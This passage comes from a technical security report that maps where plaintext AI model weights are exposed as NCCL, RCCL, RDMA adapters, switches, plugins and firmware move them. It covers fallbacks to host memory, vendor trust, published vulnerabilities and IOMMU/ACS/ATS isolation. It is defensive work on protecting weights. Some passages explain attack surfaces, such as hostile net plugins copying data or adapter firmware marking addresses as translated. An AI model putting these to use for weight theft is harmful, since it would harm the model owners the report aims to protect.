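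NCCL's intermediate buffer is now optional, which is the most important change for this trace. In NCCL 2.24, NVIDIA extended user-buffer registration to collective operations across machines. A program can register the memory that already holds the weights, so NCCL needs fewer copies into its own buffers.

Registration reduces copying, but it also gives the adapter access to more memory. In the classic design, the adapter needs access only to the slots. Even with 64 channels, the most NCCL now allows, one connection's Simple buffers total 256 MiB. The registered shard in the example is 15.6 GB, and a remote key that covers it is much more useful to an attacker than one that covers a few slots. An inventory should therefore record which memory a job registers, as well as which library it uses.

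On some hardware, GPUDirect RDMA also no longer needs the GPU and adapter to share a PCIe switch. Since version 2.27, NCCL has used GPUDirect RDMA by default for outgoing data when a fast chip-to-chip link connects the CPU to the GPU, even if the adapter is attached to the CPU. The weights pass through the CPU chip without being stored in host memory. For Grace Blackwell machines with ConnectX-8 adapters, NVIDIA (2025) publishes reference code that uses a feature called Data Direct to send data over a direct PCIe path between the GPU and adapter.

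In systems where NVLink connects several servers, NCCL can transfer data between them over NVLink instead of through network adapters. Someone watching the adapters would miss this traffic. The NVLink switches carry it, so they belong on the list of components that handle plaintext.

Routes may also stop being fixed for the length of a job. The MCCL library of Ferrero and colleagues measures the speed of each connection during training and computes new routes when a link slows down. On a prototype with eight GPUs in two servers, switching took about 12 milliseconds and didn't interrupt training. MCCL reroutes all-gathers, including those that carry weights. With such a library, a list of links made at the start of a job could be wrong an hour later, and an eavesdropper on one adapter might see parts of the model that it would never see with fixed routes.

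### Transfers that the GPU starts itself

NCCL 2.28 added a way for GPU programs to start transfers without the proxy. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan et al., 2025) describes the design, which is mainly meant to speed up mixture-of-experts models. These models send many small, unpredictable messages and lose time whenever the GPU has to wait for the CPU.

Within a server, the GPU program gets a pointer to another GPU's memory and reads or writes it like its own. According to *NCCL EP* (2026), which builds expert-parallel communication on this interface, such access runs at the full speed of NVLink, 900 GB/s in both directions together on an H100. Between servers, there are two versions of the mechanism:

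- In the direct version, the GPU writes the work request into its own memory and notifies the adapter, which fetches the request and carries out the transfer. This needs a recent adapter that lets the GPU write to its control registers.
- In the proxy version, the GPU puts a 64-byte description of the transfer into a queue in host memory, and a CPU thread passes it on to the adapter. This works with any adapter that supports GPUDirect RDMA.

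NCCL chooses between the direct and proxy versions when it creates the communicator, and falls back to the proxy if the hardware or drivers don't support the direct version. Falling back to the proxy puts much less plaintext at risk than falling back to host-memory buffers, because the adapter still reads most of the data directly from GPU memory, although the description in the queue can include one small value.

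The direct version removes the CPU from each transfer, but the CPU stays in the trusted computing base because host software still creates the communicator, registers the memory and sets up the connections. After setup, transfers are not visible from the CPU, so a security monitor on the host would be unable to observe them. Hamidouche and colleagues list host-side inspection and tracing as an advantage of the proxy version, while the direct version can only be debugged with tools on the GPU.

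Access is also broader, because each GPU registers a "window" of its memory and every other GPU in the group receives a handle containing the remote key. In a 128-GPU job, each GPU could then write into the memory of 127 others without any action on their part. Hamidouche and colleagues present an interface with an operation for writing remote memory, and *NCCL EP* also lists one for reading it. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.30.4* restricts the read operation to the direct version and excludes some hardware, including Ampere-generation GPUs.

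The data a hostile GPU program could read depends on what the windows contain. If they contain only tokens on their way to experts, the weights are out of reach through this interface. If a program registers its weights as a window, any member of the group may be able to fetch them, even in an expert-parallel job that never sends weights. According to AMD's *Device-Initiated Communication*, windows can also include host memory, so a transfer started by the GPU may involve data outside GPU memory.

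NVSHMEM, an older NVIDIA library, also lets GPUs start transfers but uses a different memory model. Each process contributes memory to a shared heap, and a GPU program uses pointers to address other processes' memory. DeepEP, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models, was built on NVSHMEM, and Hamidouche and colleagues adapted it to NCCL. DeepEP's high-throughput mode needs 24 queue pairs. NCCL provides four contexts (each a channel between GPU and adapter) per communicator, so the adapted version creates six communicators and registers its buffers with all of them. An auditor who counted communicators would therefore overestimate how many groups exchange data.

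These libraries are becoming harder to tell apart from the outside. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* includes a contributed interface that accepts NVSHMEM-style calls and carries them out with NCCL. Amazon also contributed a direct version for its EFA adapters to the release, so NCCL's direct version no longer requires an NVIDIA network card.

### RCCL, Gloo and transfer engines

RCCL follows NCCL closely enough that the same trace applies to AMD GPUs, with AMD's driver making GPU memory available to the adapter. The differences are mostly in the defaults. For example, when a buffer consists of several separate pieces of physical memory, RCCL copies the data through its internal buffers unless the operator turns on piece-by-piece registration. RCCL also has no counterpart to NCCL's use of NVLink switches for reductions, so AMD systems lack that location for plaintext. For GPU-started transfers,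 RCCL can use either a proxy or AMD's rocSHMEM library.

According to *RCCL environment variables*, a support note for the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, which has AMD GPUs, RCCL tries to use LUMI's management network by default, and users have to name the high-speed network explicitly. If RCCL also fell back to sockets, plaintext weights could end up on the management network. That network is meant for administration, and its operators may not have planned for weights on it.

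Gloo is simpler and, in its usual role, leaves data more exposed. When a PyTorch program gives Gloo data from a GPU, PyTorch copies the data into host memory, runs the exchange there, and copies the result back, even though Gloo itself supports GPUDirect. If a job switches from NCCL to Gloo as a workaround, its weights move into host memory on every participating machine.

Inference services often also use transfer engines, such as Mooncake, which came out of Moonshot AI's Kimi service, and NVIDIA's NIXL. These have no rings or collective operations. A program registers some memory and gives the other side a description of it, and then one side reads or writes the other's memory directly. Transfer engines mainly move the KV cache, the intermediate results a model keeps for text it has already processed, but they can move weights just as well. Licker and colleagues' fabric-lib transfers weights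 in much the same way.

Both engines can handle host memory as well as GPU memory, and Mooncake also pools host memory across machines as a shared store, so the location of the plaintext depends on the inference program's configuration. NCCL doesn't handle these transfers, so they won't appear in its logs. A service that uses NCCL within each copy of the model and NIXL between machines therefore needs two separate checks.

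### Checking which path a job uses

NCCL can log its choice of path. The setting NCCL_DEBUG=INFO turns on the messages, and NCCL_DEBUG_SUBSYS has to include NET because the default selection leaves out network messages. In a sample log that NVIDIA publishes for its HPC-X toolkit, the line for a healthy connection ends in "via NET/UCX/0/GDRDMA", where UCX is the network software and GDRDMA is GPUDirect RDMA.

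| In the log | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| A network connection ending in "/GDRDMA" | The adapter uses GPU memory directly |
| A network connection without that ending | The data goes through host memory |
| "GPU Direct RDMA Disabled for HCA" | That adapter can't use GPU memory |
| "NET/Socket" | Sockets, with host memory at both ends |
| "SHM" between two GPUs in one server | Shared host memory |

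On a server without NVLink, GPUDirect RDMA may appear only for receiving, so it's important to check sending and receiving separately. In NVIDIA's sample, a line ending in "read 1" comes before each sending connection, and a line ending in "read 0" comes before a receiving connection.

Two posts on NVIDIA's forum include logs of a fallback on DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. Both logs contain the "Disabled" message. In *Collective operations timeout on dual spark during distributed training*, the user blames the adapter's software library for lacking a function that NCCL needs to register GPU memory through dma-buf. In *GPU Direct RDMA Not Working on DGX Spark Systems*, the user blames installing the GPU driver before the network driver, which left nvidia-peermem without the parts it needed. These are the users' own diagnoses. The CPU and GPU of a DGX Spark share the same memory, so the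 fallback exposes little that wasn't already exposed. On an ordinary server, the same installation mistake would put plaintext weights in host memory.

A fallback to sockets is usually slow enough for someone to notice, but on PCIe systems, staging outgoing data in host memory can be slightly faster than reading it from the GPU, so speed is not a reliable warning sign. NCCL Inspector's records don't identify the link, so Jia and colleagues had to infer it from the GPUs' locations.

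A few checks on the server itself help to explain what the log shows:

- The command "lsmod" shows whether nvidia-peermem is loaded. A missing module is only a problem if dma-buf isn't available either.
- "nvidia-smi topo -p2p" shows which GPUs can reach each other's memory, over PCIe or NVLink.
- The file /proc/driver/nvidia/params shows whether a GH200, GB200 or GB300 system uses CDMM.
- The benchmark "ib_write_bw" can run with host memory and then with GPU memory, which NVIDIA recommends for tracking down GPUDirect problems.

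The benchmark shows only what the hardware can do. A job may still use another path, so its own log is better evidence. The log has to cover every process, because one server that restarted without nvidia-peermem can stage weights in host memory while the rest of the cluster works as intended.

Operators can make some fallbacks cause an error instead of passing unnoticed. Setting NCCL_NET to IB makes NCCL use its InfiniBand and RoCE transport and stops it from switching to sockets automatically. Since version 2.30, setting NCCL_IGNORE_NET_MISMATCH to 0 stops a job from starting if some processes see fewer network devices than others. NCCL_SHM_DISABLE turns off the shared-memory transport, but the traffic then goes over the network, possibly through sockets. GPUDirect RDMA is harder to enforce. NCCL dropped the old setting that forced it in version 2.4.0, and the replacement only limits how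 far apart the GPU and adapter can be.

Users can override such settings because RCCL reads the user's configuration file before the administrator's and uses the first value it finds. NCCL 2.31 added diagnostics that compare the settings of all processes in a job. These would catch one server with a different configuration, but not a bad setting that is the same everywhere. They only print a report and never stop the job.

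## Counting the code and the vendors

Transferring weights between two machines depends on more than a dozen pieces of software and firmware. Some handle the weights, and others determine who can access them. For each piece, the owner of the weights needs to know who supplies it, whether outsiders can read its source code, how much control it has over the rest of the system, and how much code somebody has to review.

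Debian, a Linux distribution, publishes line counts for the software it packages. It uses SLOCCount, which according to Debian counts physical source lines. That measure leaves out blank lines and comments. *Linux / Drivers / Infiniband*, an automated report on code quality, gives the figure for Linux's RDMA code.

Programs use the GPU through NVIDIA's CUDA runtime and user-mode driver. Libfabric is a network library that Amazon's NCCL plugin uses to reach EFA, Amazon's network adapter. Unified Fabric Manager is NVIDIA's commercial product for running an InfiniBand network. A data processing unit (DPU), such as NVIDIA's BlueField, is a network adapter with general-purpose processor cores and its own operating system.

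| Component | Supplier | Source | Role | Privilege | Lines of C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL 2.22.3 | NVIDIA | Open | Holds plaintext | The job's process | Debian: 37,122 |
| RCCL 5.4.3 | AMD | Open | Holds plaintext | The job's process | Debian: 40,074 |
| Gloo, December 2023 | Meta and contributors | Open | Holds plaintext | The job's process | Debian: 21,546 |
| Network plugin for NCCL | Cloud provider or adapter maker | Varies | Holds plaintext | The job's process | Unknown where closed |
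| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | NVIDIA | Closed | Holds plaintext | The job's process | Unknown |
| rdma-core 61.0 | Adapter makers and contributors | Open | Can grant access | The job's process | Debian: 176,798 |
| libfabric 2.1.0 | Adapter makers and contributors | Open | Can grant access | The job's process | Debian: 387,879 |
| Linux RDMA subsystem and adapter drivers | Linux developers and adapter makers | Open | Can grant access | Operating system kernel | About 324,000 |
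| NVIDIA GPU kernel modules 555.58.02 | NVIDIA | Open | Can grant access | Operating system kernel | Debian: 1,172,383 |
| GPU firmware | GPU maker | Closed | Can grant access | Control of the GPU | Unknown |
| Adapter firmware | Adapter maker | Closed | Holds plaintext | Control of the adapter | Unknown |
| Switch firmware and operating system | Switch maker | Mostly closed | Holds plaintext, or only ciphertext if the servers encrypt | Control of the switch | Unknown |
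| OpenSM 3.3.23, a subnet manager | Open-source contributors | Open | Can grant access | The whole network | Debian: 97,383 |
| Unified Fabric Manager | NVIDIA | Closed | Can grant access | The whole network | Unknown |
| DPU software | DPU maker | Partly closed | Holds plaintext if it processes the traffic | Control of the DPU | Unknown |

On a server with NVIDIA GPUs and RDMA adapters, NCCL, rdma-core, the Linux RDMA code and the GPU kernel modules total about 1.7 million lines. The GPU modules account for more than two thirds of that, and NCCL for about 2%. A review of NCCL alone therefore leaves out almost all the open-source code on the weights' path. The rest of the Linux kernel runs with the same privilege as the drivers and would add many more lines.

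### What the counts include

The packages differ in what they include, so their line counts are only roughly comparable. NVIDIA keeps NCCL's tests in a separate repository, according to its project page, *NCCL*, so nearly all of the 37,122 lines belong to the library. The tally has no entry for CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and may leave out some code that runs on the GPU. The libfabric figure includes a test suite. The rdma-core figure includes tests and the libraries for every adapter the package supports, and the package also contains 15,496 lines of Python. NVIDIA's kernel modules include code for driving displays, which a training server has little use for.

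The NCCL count is also old. Debian has 2.22.3 in its stable release and lists 2.29.7 for the unstable branch on its *nvidia-nccl* page. NVIDIA has since added registered user buffers across machines, transfers that the GPU starts, and diagnostics, so the current version of NCCL is probably larger. RCCL 5.4.3 is even older.

The Linux figure of about 324,000 lines is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 230,790 lines inside functions by their 71.3% share of the code. Both numbers come from the code-quality report, which doesn't name a kernel version. In that report, 229 of the 9,576 functions are longer than 100 lines, and together they contain 36,566 lines. Long functions are hard to review, so these would be a sensible place to spend extra time.

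Much of this code never runs on a given machine. A copy of Linux that Google publishes has 15 directories of RDMA hardware drivers from roughly ten companies, including NVIDIA, Intel, Broadcom, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei. A server normally loads only the driver for the adapter it has. The rdma-core description, *RDMA Core Userspace Libraries and Daemons*, lists a matching library component for each kernel driver, and a server normally loads only the one for its adapter. An inventory should therefore record which modules are loaded as well as which packages are installed.

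Because several companies are involved, the code also has many authors. Ecosyste.ms' *rdma-core* page lists 475 contributors and 7,792 changes. The busiest contributor made about 9% of the changes. Any contributor could introduce a flaw, by accident or on purpose, but others can see the change. With closed firmware, outsiders don't know how many authors there are or what they changed.

Reviewing open source code is only useful if the code matches the program that runs. NVIDIA recommends its own "official and tested builds" of NCCL, and anyone who installs one is trusting NVIDIA's build system as well as the code. They can avoid this by compiling NCCL themselves, which takes a single command once CUDA is installed. Google's gIB package, which connects NCCL to Google's network, includes a precompiled NCCL. Google Cloud publishes a SHA-256 checksum for each container image, so a customer can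 confirm that the download is the file Google released, but not which source code it was built from.

### The code nobody outside can count

The kernel modules that NVIDIA open-sourced are only part of its GPU driver. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found that the driver works with at least three small processors inside the H100 GPU, all running closed firmware. One of them, the GPU System Processor, initialises the GPU and manages its resources. When the server starts, the open driver supplies this processor's firmware, and another of the three processors verifies NVIDIA's signature before the firmware runs.

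The signature shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware. It doesn't protect against NVIDIA's own mistakes, or against a change that someone secretly made before signing.

Gu and colleagues had to infer what these processors do by adding recording code to the open driver, replacing some closed libraries with modified ones, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They still could not determine which processor produces the report that proves a GPU is genuine. An NVIDIA conference talk named one processor, and the patents named another. The researchers note that this doesn't affect security, since the owner has to trust both. But an operator has little chance of judging how well the firmware does a job if specialists at IBM and Ohio State University can't establish which processor does it.

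Adapter firmware is the larger gap for weights in transit. This closed code controls the adapter as it reads plaintext directly from GPU memory, enforces the remote keys, and sends the data out. Even if the open driver had no flaws, the adapter could still send a copy somewhere else.

### Code that handles data and code that sets it up

Some components act on every transfer, and others only prepare for it. For a job that uses RDMA, the work is divided as follows:

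| Component | At setup | On each transfer |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL's GPU code | Nothing | Copies the weights and adds up gradients |
| NCCL's proxy and network plugin | Connect queue pairs and register memory | Request the transfer |
| rdma-core | Asks the kernel for queue pairs and memory regions | Passes the request to the adapter |
| Linux RDMA driver | Creates them | Normally nothing |
| GPU kernel modules | Open GPU memory to the adapter | Normally nothing |
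| Adapter firmware and hardware | Store addresses and keys | Read, send and write the weights |
| Switches | Receive their routes | Carry the data |
| Subnet manager (InfiniBand only) | Assigns addresses, routes and partitions | Nothing |

The two largest pieces of open code on the host, the GPU modules and the Linux RDMA code, are used almost entirely for setup. Knowing this helps locate plaintext but is of little use for judging risk. An adapter keeps using the permissions it received at setup, so one wrong address range can expose memory until the job ends. Kernel code can also read any host memory and load further drivers, whether or not it takes part in a transfer. If the job falls back to sockets, the kernel also copies every byte of the weights.

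NCCL's source code has a separate file for each way of moving data. Hu and colleagues list three for use inside a server (p2p.cc, shm.cc and nvls.cc) and three for traffic between servers (net_ib.cc, net_socket.cc and coll_net.cc). A reviewer who has read a job's log can start with the files that job uses.

### Plugins

NCCL loads outside code at runtime through plugins. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) describes four types: net plugins carry out network transfers, tuners choose how to perform each collective operation, profilers record what happens, and env plugins set NCCL's options. All of them run as native code inside the job's process, with its full privileges and no sandbox. A profiler does not need to read the weights, but nothing in NCCL prevents it from doing so.

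The weights themselves pass through the net plugin. Zheng wrote one that wraps NCCL's socket transport and runs a small program at every send and receive to count bytes. It slowed transfers by less than 2%. A hostile plugin in the same position could copy the data instead. Copying would add more overhead than counting, but the slowdown might be just as hard to notice.

A tuner can expose weights without reading them. It chooses among NCCL's three protocols, and one, LL, always puts traffic between machines into host memory. A badly configured tuner could therefore move plaintext out of the GPU while the job kept working. An env plugin can have a similar effect because it can change the settings that control GPUDirect RDMA.

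Google's package shows how easily such code gets installed. The package's env plugin loads automatically with NCCL 2.28.7 or later and applies the settings Google considers best for the machine. Its profiler plugin, CoMMA, has loaded by default since June 2025, and Google has published an open-source version. The package also writes to NCCL's system-wide configuration file if it has permission. These features save customers a lot of tuning, but an administrator who installs this one network package also changes several components that run alongside the weights.

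Zheng proposes replacing native tuner and profiler code with eBPF, a restricted type of program that Linux already uses for packet filtering. A checker examines each program before it runs and rejects unsafe memory access and endless loops. It accepted seven safe programs and rejected seven with deliberate faults, and the extra time per decision was at most 130 nanoseconds. The approach reduces crashes and memory corruption but adds code that must be trusted, including the checker and a compiler. The checker also can't detect bad decisions. One test program that restricted NCCL to a single channel passed and cut throughput by 87–95%. A program that always chose LL would presumably pass too.

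### Switches that add gradients

NVIDIA's SHARP feature moves part of a collective operation into the network. In an ordinary all-reduce, GPUs exchange gradients and add them themselves. With SHARP, each server sends its gradients to a switch, which adds up the values from all its ports and sends one sum to the switch above. The switch at the top of this tree computes the total and sends it back down, and each switch on the way copies it to every server below.

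The benefit is less traffic. If S is the size of the gradients and k the number of GPUs, a ring all-reduce makes each GPU send:

2 × (k − 1) / k × S

When eight GPUs each hold 256 MB of gradients, each GPU sends 448 MB to add them together. If a switch does the adding, each GPU sends only 256 MB.

The switch can't compute the sum on data under ordinary encryption, because adding two encrypted values doesn't give the encrypted sum. It would need the decryption key, and would then handle plaintext again. An operator must therefore choose between SHARP and ordinary encryption from GPU to GPU.

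The top switch is an especially good place to spy on a training run because it holds the finished sum of its group's gradients. An eavesdropper could use that sum to keep an earlier copy of the model, or part of it, up to date. Turning SHARP off makes it possible to encrypt the gradients, but does not by itself protect them, because a switch that only forwards unencrypted data can still read it.

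Between servers, NCCL uses SHARP only if the operator turns on NCCL_COLLNET_ENABLE. The equivalent for GPUs connected by NVLink is NVLS, which uses the NVLink switches. Operators may be using NVLS without having chosen it. Zheng found that NCCL 2.29.7 selected it for all-reduces of every size on a server with eight B300 GPUs.

Zheng also found that the ring method was 17% slower than NVLS for an 8 GiB all-reduce but 27% faster for an 8 MiB one, and that it kept some advantage between 4 and 128 MiB. At least on this server, the performance case for summing data in the switch is therefore strong for large transfers and absent for medium ones. Ring traffic on the same machine still crosses the NVLink switches, so using the ring method would keep plaintext out of them only if the links were encrypted.

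### One supplier or several

The number of companies involved in a transfer depends on how an operator buys the system. The table compares an all-NVIDIA InfiniBand cluster, a cluster of AMD GPUs with Broadcom adapters on Ethernet, and Google's A4 machines.

| Layer | All NVIDIA | AMD and Broadcom | Google A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, its driver and firmware | NVIDIA | AMD | NVIDIA |
| Collective library | NVIDIA | AMD | NVIDIA, in Google's package |
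| Plugins | NVIDIA | AMD or Broadcom | Google |
| Adapter and firmware | NVIDIA | Broadcom | NVIDIA hardware in Google's design |
| Switches | NVIDIA | A switch maker | Google |
| Subnet manager | NVIDIA | None needed | None needed |
| Companies | 1 | 3, or 2 if AMD or Broadcom supplies the switches | 2 |

The middle cluster's vendor count drops to two only if AMD or Broadcom also supplies the complete switches. All three systems also depend on Linux, rdma-core, and the makers of the processor and the server.

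RCCL is less independent of NVIDIA than the table suggests. *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026) notes that it extends NCCL's design to AMD GPUs. A mistake in code that the two libraries share could affect both clusters, and a fix has to reach AMD's copy separately.

The usual argument for several suppliers is that one company's failure then does less damage. This works for availability, since a cluster with two kinds of adapter can keep running if one of them fails. It works less well for secrecy. If every supplier's component holds plaintext, a thief needs only the weakest. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of someone stealing its signing keys or planting code in its products, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n companies is compromised is:

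1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

That gives 5% for one company and about 14% for three. The 5% is only an illustration, and the formula applies to failures of whole companies. Ordinary programming mistakes depend more on the amount and quality of the code than on which company it comes from.

Relying on a single supplier has a different weakness. Someone who gets into NVIDIA's development systems might compromise the GPU, the adapter and the switch of an all-NVIDIA cluster together, with no other company's component in place to detect it. Using several suppliers improves secrecy if the weights stay safe until two of them fail. For example, if one company's GPUs encrypt the traffic and another company's switches carry it, a compromised switch doesn't reveal the weights. Without encryption, buying switches from another company only adds a party to trust.

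In the cloud, the supplier also runs the system. Google, for example, writes the plugins, operates the switches and has physical access to the servers, so its customers have to trust its staff as well as its code.

More parties can also slow updates. Google's release notes list the same version of rdma-core, 2307mlnx47, in all six releases from December 2024 to May 2026, while the bundled NCCL went from 2.23.4 to 2.30.4. The version number doesn't show whether Google added security fixes of its own. NCCL 2.30.4 also predates 2.30.7, in which NVIDIA fixed the fault that let an outside request hang the proxy. Customers don't have to wait for Google's next bundle, because they can install NCCL from NVIDIA and use it with a separate package that contains only the plugins.

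### Published vulnerabilities

Some of the most serious recent reports concern switches. *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026), from the South Korean security company AhnLab, describes two high-severity flaws in Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches. One, CVE-2026-24183, lets an attacker gain higher privileges. The other, a buffer overflow in the handling of LLDP, can let an attacker run code on the switch. Devices use LLDP to announce themselves to their direct neighbours, so a compromised server cabled to the switch might be enough to exploit the flaw. An attacker who runs code on a switch is well placed to capture unencrypted weights.

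The same update covers NVOS, the operating system of NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, which also runs in GB300 systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists NVOS versions before 25.0.2.4438 and 25.0.2.6077 as affected. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (License System) Products February 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) indicates that operators also had to update in the winter, and names both Cumulus Linux and NVOS. Switches can be awkward to update because restarting them interrupts jobs, so an inventory should record their versions too.

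A week after the August switch notice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) reported vulnerabilities in multiple versions of Unified Fabric Manager. The advisory does not give their severity or effect. Any flaw in this product is worth checking because whoever controls the manager may be able to change which machines can communicate.

Reported flaws in adapters and DPUs have had lower severity ratings. NVIDIA's index of security bulletins lists a medium-severity one for its ConnectX adapters from April 2023. In March 2026 NVIDIA fixed two flaws in SNAP-4, software that runs on its DPUs and presents network storage to a server as if it were a local disk. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Megatron LM) Products March 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) describes them as a pointer error in the storage path and a miscalculated buffer size, each with a severity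 of 6.8 out of 10. Storage software matters here because checkpoints and weights loaded at start-up may pass through it.

NVIDIA released those fixes together with others for AI frameworks. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA patches multiple flaws including critical RCE vulnerability in Apex* lists medium ratings for SNAP-4 and for a microcontroller in B300 systems, but high ratings for Megatron LM and NeMo, two frameworks for training language models. A training framework typically runs in the same process as NCCL and has the same access to the weights, so an attacker who takes over the framework can get the weights without attacking the network.

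A small mistake in Intel's RDMA driver for Linux, CVE-2023-25775, could let an unauthenticated attacker use network access to gain privileges. The driver allowed zero-length memory regions, and the adapter did not check whether requests to them stayed within bounds. The kernel fix refuses such regions in most cases. The faulty code ran only at setup, but the missing check affected the transfers that followed.

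Zheng cites bug reports about NCCL's plugins. NCCL Inspector, the profiler that can help identify traffic carrying weights, crashed production training jobs because of a deadlock and a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Profiler plugins also caused crashes on servers with several GPUs. The reported effect was lost work, but attackers can sometimes exploit a use-after-free to read memory or run code. Operators who use Inspector to audit a job should keep it up to date and consider unloading it afterwards.

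The number of recorded vulnerabilities is a poor basis for ranking components. Researchers can inspect little of the closed firmware in adapters, so they are less likely to find its flaws. Suppliers also count differently. The Linux kernel project assigns CVE numbers to a very wide range of bug fixes, including many that nobody has shown to be exploitable. A hardware company decides which of its flaws to announce and may cover several in one bulletin. A short list can therefore result from careful engineering, little scrutiny or a reluctance to publish.

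Severity ratings have a similar limit, because they describe a flaw in general and don't account for what a particular machine holds. A medium-rated flaw that lets someone read an adapter's memory could be the most serious one in a cluster whose adapters carry a frontier model's weights. Operators need to re-rate each flaw based on the component's role in their own inventory.

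## Checking what kernel bypass does to memory isolation

An operating system normally isolates programs from each other by handling their requests to the hardware. With kernel bypass, it handles these requests only during setup, so afterwards the hardware has to prevent one program from accessing another's data.

Kernel bypass makes plaintext weights safer from some attackers because the kernel no longer copies them. It leaves the weights more exposed to others because the kernel can no longer inspect, log or stop a transfer.

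### The checks that remain after setup

A program gets a remote key by registering memory. According to *On Demand Paging for User-level Networking* (Liss, 2013), memory registered on Mellanox (now NVIDIA) adapters must already belong to the program's address space, and registration fixes it in place. The program also chooses access flags, which determine whether remote machines may read the region, write to it, or both.

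The kernel handles these requests but exercises little control over them. According to *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Linux records that a process created a queue pair and otherwise passes the command through to the adapter. Linux has no hook that lets an administrator approve or refuse individual queue pairs and memory regions.

Each queue pair and each region belongs to a protection domain, and a queue pair can reach only the regions in its own domain. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *NeVerMore*, and Xing, Hsu and colleagues, in *Bedrock*, describe what the adapter checks when a remote machine asks to read or write memory:

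1. The checksums are correct.
2. The queue pair exists, and the packet comes from the network address at the other end of its connection.
3. The packet has the expected sequence number.
4. The remote key matches a region that the queue pair may use.
5. The access flags allow the operation.
6. The requested addresses lie inside the region.

If the queue pair, key or address is wrong, the adapter drops the request without notifying the receiving program. Almost everything on the list describes the destination, and the only check on the sender, the second, identifies the machine but not the program. Anyone who has the right numbers and sends from the right address therefore passes the checks.

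Two other hardware mechanisms limit which memory devices and programs can reach. The IOMMU restricts a device to the addresses the kernel has mapped for it. Inside the GPU, page tables determine which memory each GPU program can use. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's kernel driver allocates these tables in the GPU's own memory and that the GPU's memory management unit enforces them.

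| Check | What sets it up | What enforces it | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection domains, keys and access flags | The program, through the kernel's RDMA driver | The network adapter | One connection's memory from another's |
| I/O address mappings | The kernel | The IOMMU | The memory a device needs from the rest |
| GPU page tables | The GPU driver | The GPU | One GPU program's memory from another's |

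The IOMMU's checks and the adapter's checks can't substitute for each other. If two jobs share an adapter that appears to the machine as a single device, the IOMMU applies the same limits to both, so only the adapter can keep their memory apart.

### How PCIe traffic gets around the IOMMU

The IOMMU sits near the processor, at the top of the PCIe tree, while the GPU and the adapter often share a PCIe switch further down. The Linux kernel document *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support* explains that traffic between two such devices may never reach the top. Access control services (ACS), a group of settings on PCIe switches and root ports, determine whether it does. One setting redirects requests between devices up the tree, where the IOMMU can check them. Another checks that a device is not using another device's identifier.

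The detour is slow, and address translation services (ATS) avoid it. The adapter asks the IOMMU for a physical address in advance, keeps the answer, and marks later requests as already translated. A PCIe switch can then forward the marked requests directly to the GPU. That leaves three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Route from adapter to GPU | When the IOMMU checks an address | Typical use |
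|---|---|---|---|
| ACS off | Directly through the PCIe switch | Never | Physical servers |
| ACS on, ATS off | Up to the processor and back down | On every request | Virtual machines, at reduced speed |
| ACS and ATS on | Directly through the PCIe switch | When the adapter asks for a translation | Virtual machines, at full speed |

For the third arrangement, NVIDIA says to turn on ACS source validation, request and completion redirection, upstream forwarding and direct translated traffic, and to turn off translation blocking and egress control. ATS is off by default on NVIDIA's adapters. The ACS settings are lost at every reboot, so the host has to run a script to restore them. AMD likewise advises turning ACS off on physical servers and using it with ATS on virtualised ones.

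ATS carries a security risk that performance guides leave out. The PCIe switch doesn't check that an address marked as translated came from the IOMMU. Compromised adapter firmware could mark any address as translated, so with ATS on, the IOMMU's protection depends partly on the firmware it is supposed to confine.

Turning ACS off affects every device below the switch. According to a kernel patch series on syzbot, an automated kernel-testing service, Linux puts two devices in the same IOMMU group if one can send traffic to the other. Sagar's *PCI*, a change that gives administrators finer control over ACS, adds that all the devices in a group have to go to the same virtual machine because nothing isolates them from each other. The kernel can't determine the right settings for a given workload, so an administrator has to choose them.

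On a server dedicated to one job, turning ACS off may be reasonable, but the operator then has to trust every device under the same switch, including storage adapters. If several customers share the server, turning ACS off could let a device assigned to one customer reach a GPU assigned to another.

### A socket transfer and a GPUDirect transfer compared

Taranov (2022), in *Exploiting RDMA Mistakes in NVMe-oF Storage Applications*, draws the two paths next to each other. For weights that start and end in GPU memory, they differ as follows:

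| Component | Socket transfer | GPUDirect RDMA transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The job's process | Has the weights in a host buffer | Directs the transfer while the weights stay in GPU memory |
| Main memory | Holds plaintext, in the program's buffer and the kernel's | Holds keys and addresses but no weights |
| Kernel network code | Copies the weights and can filter or log the traffic | Takes no part |
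| Kernel drivers | Move data between the GPU, main memory and the adapter | Create the mappings before the first transfer |
| IOMMU | Can limit the adapter to host buffers | Often not on the path |
| Network adapter | Reads and writes host buffers | Reads and writes GPU memory, and enforces the keys |
| Remote machine | Can only send data for the program to receive | Can choose which addresses to access within a region |
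| Cables and network switches | Carry plaintext unless something encrypts it | Carry plaintext unless something encrypts it |

Kernel bypass helps against an attacker who can read host memory but doesn't control the host. A kernel flaw that leaks memory contents, or a memory dump saved after a crash, could expose weights sent through sockets. With GPUDirect RDMA, the same leak might reveal remote keys but not the weights. The kernel's TCP/IP code also no longer handles plaintext weights, so a mistake there doesn't expose them. None of this applies if the job has fallen back to buffers in host memory.

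Kernel bypass does very little to protect memory from an intruder with administrator rights. Lin and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to print the locations of the GPU's page tables. They did this for analysis on their own machine, but an intruder who can load a modified driver has the same access to the driver code that creates the GPU's memory mappings.

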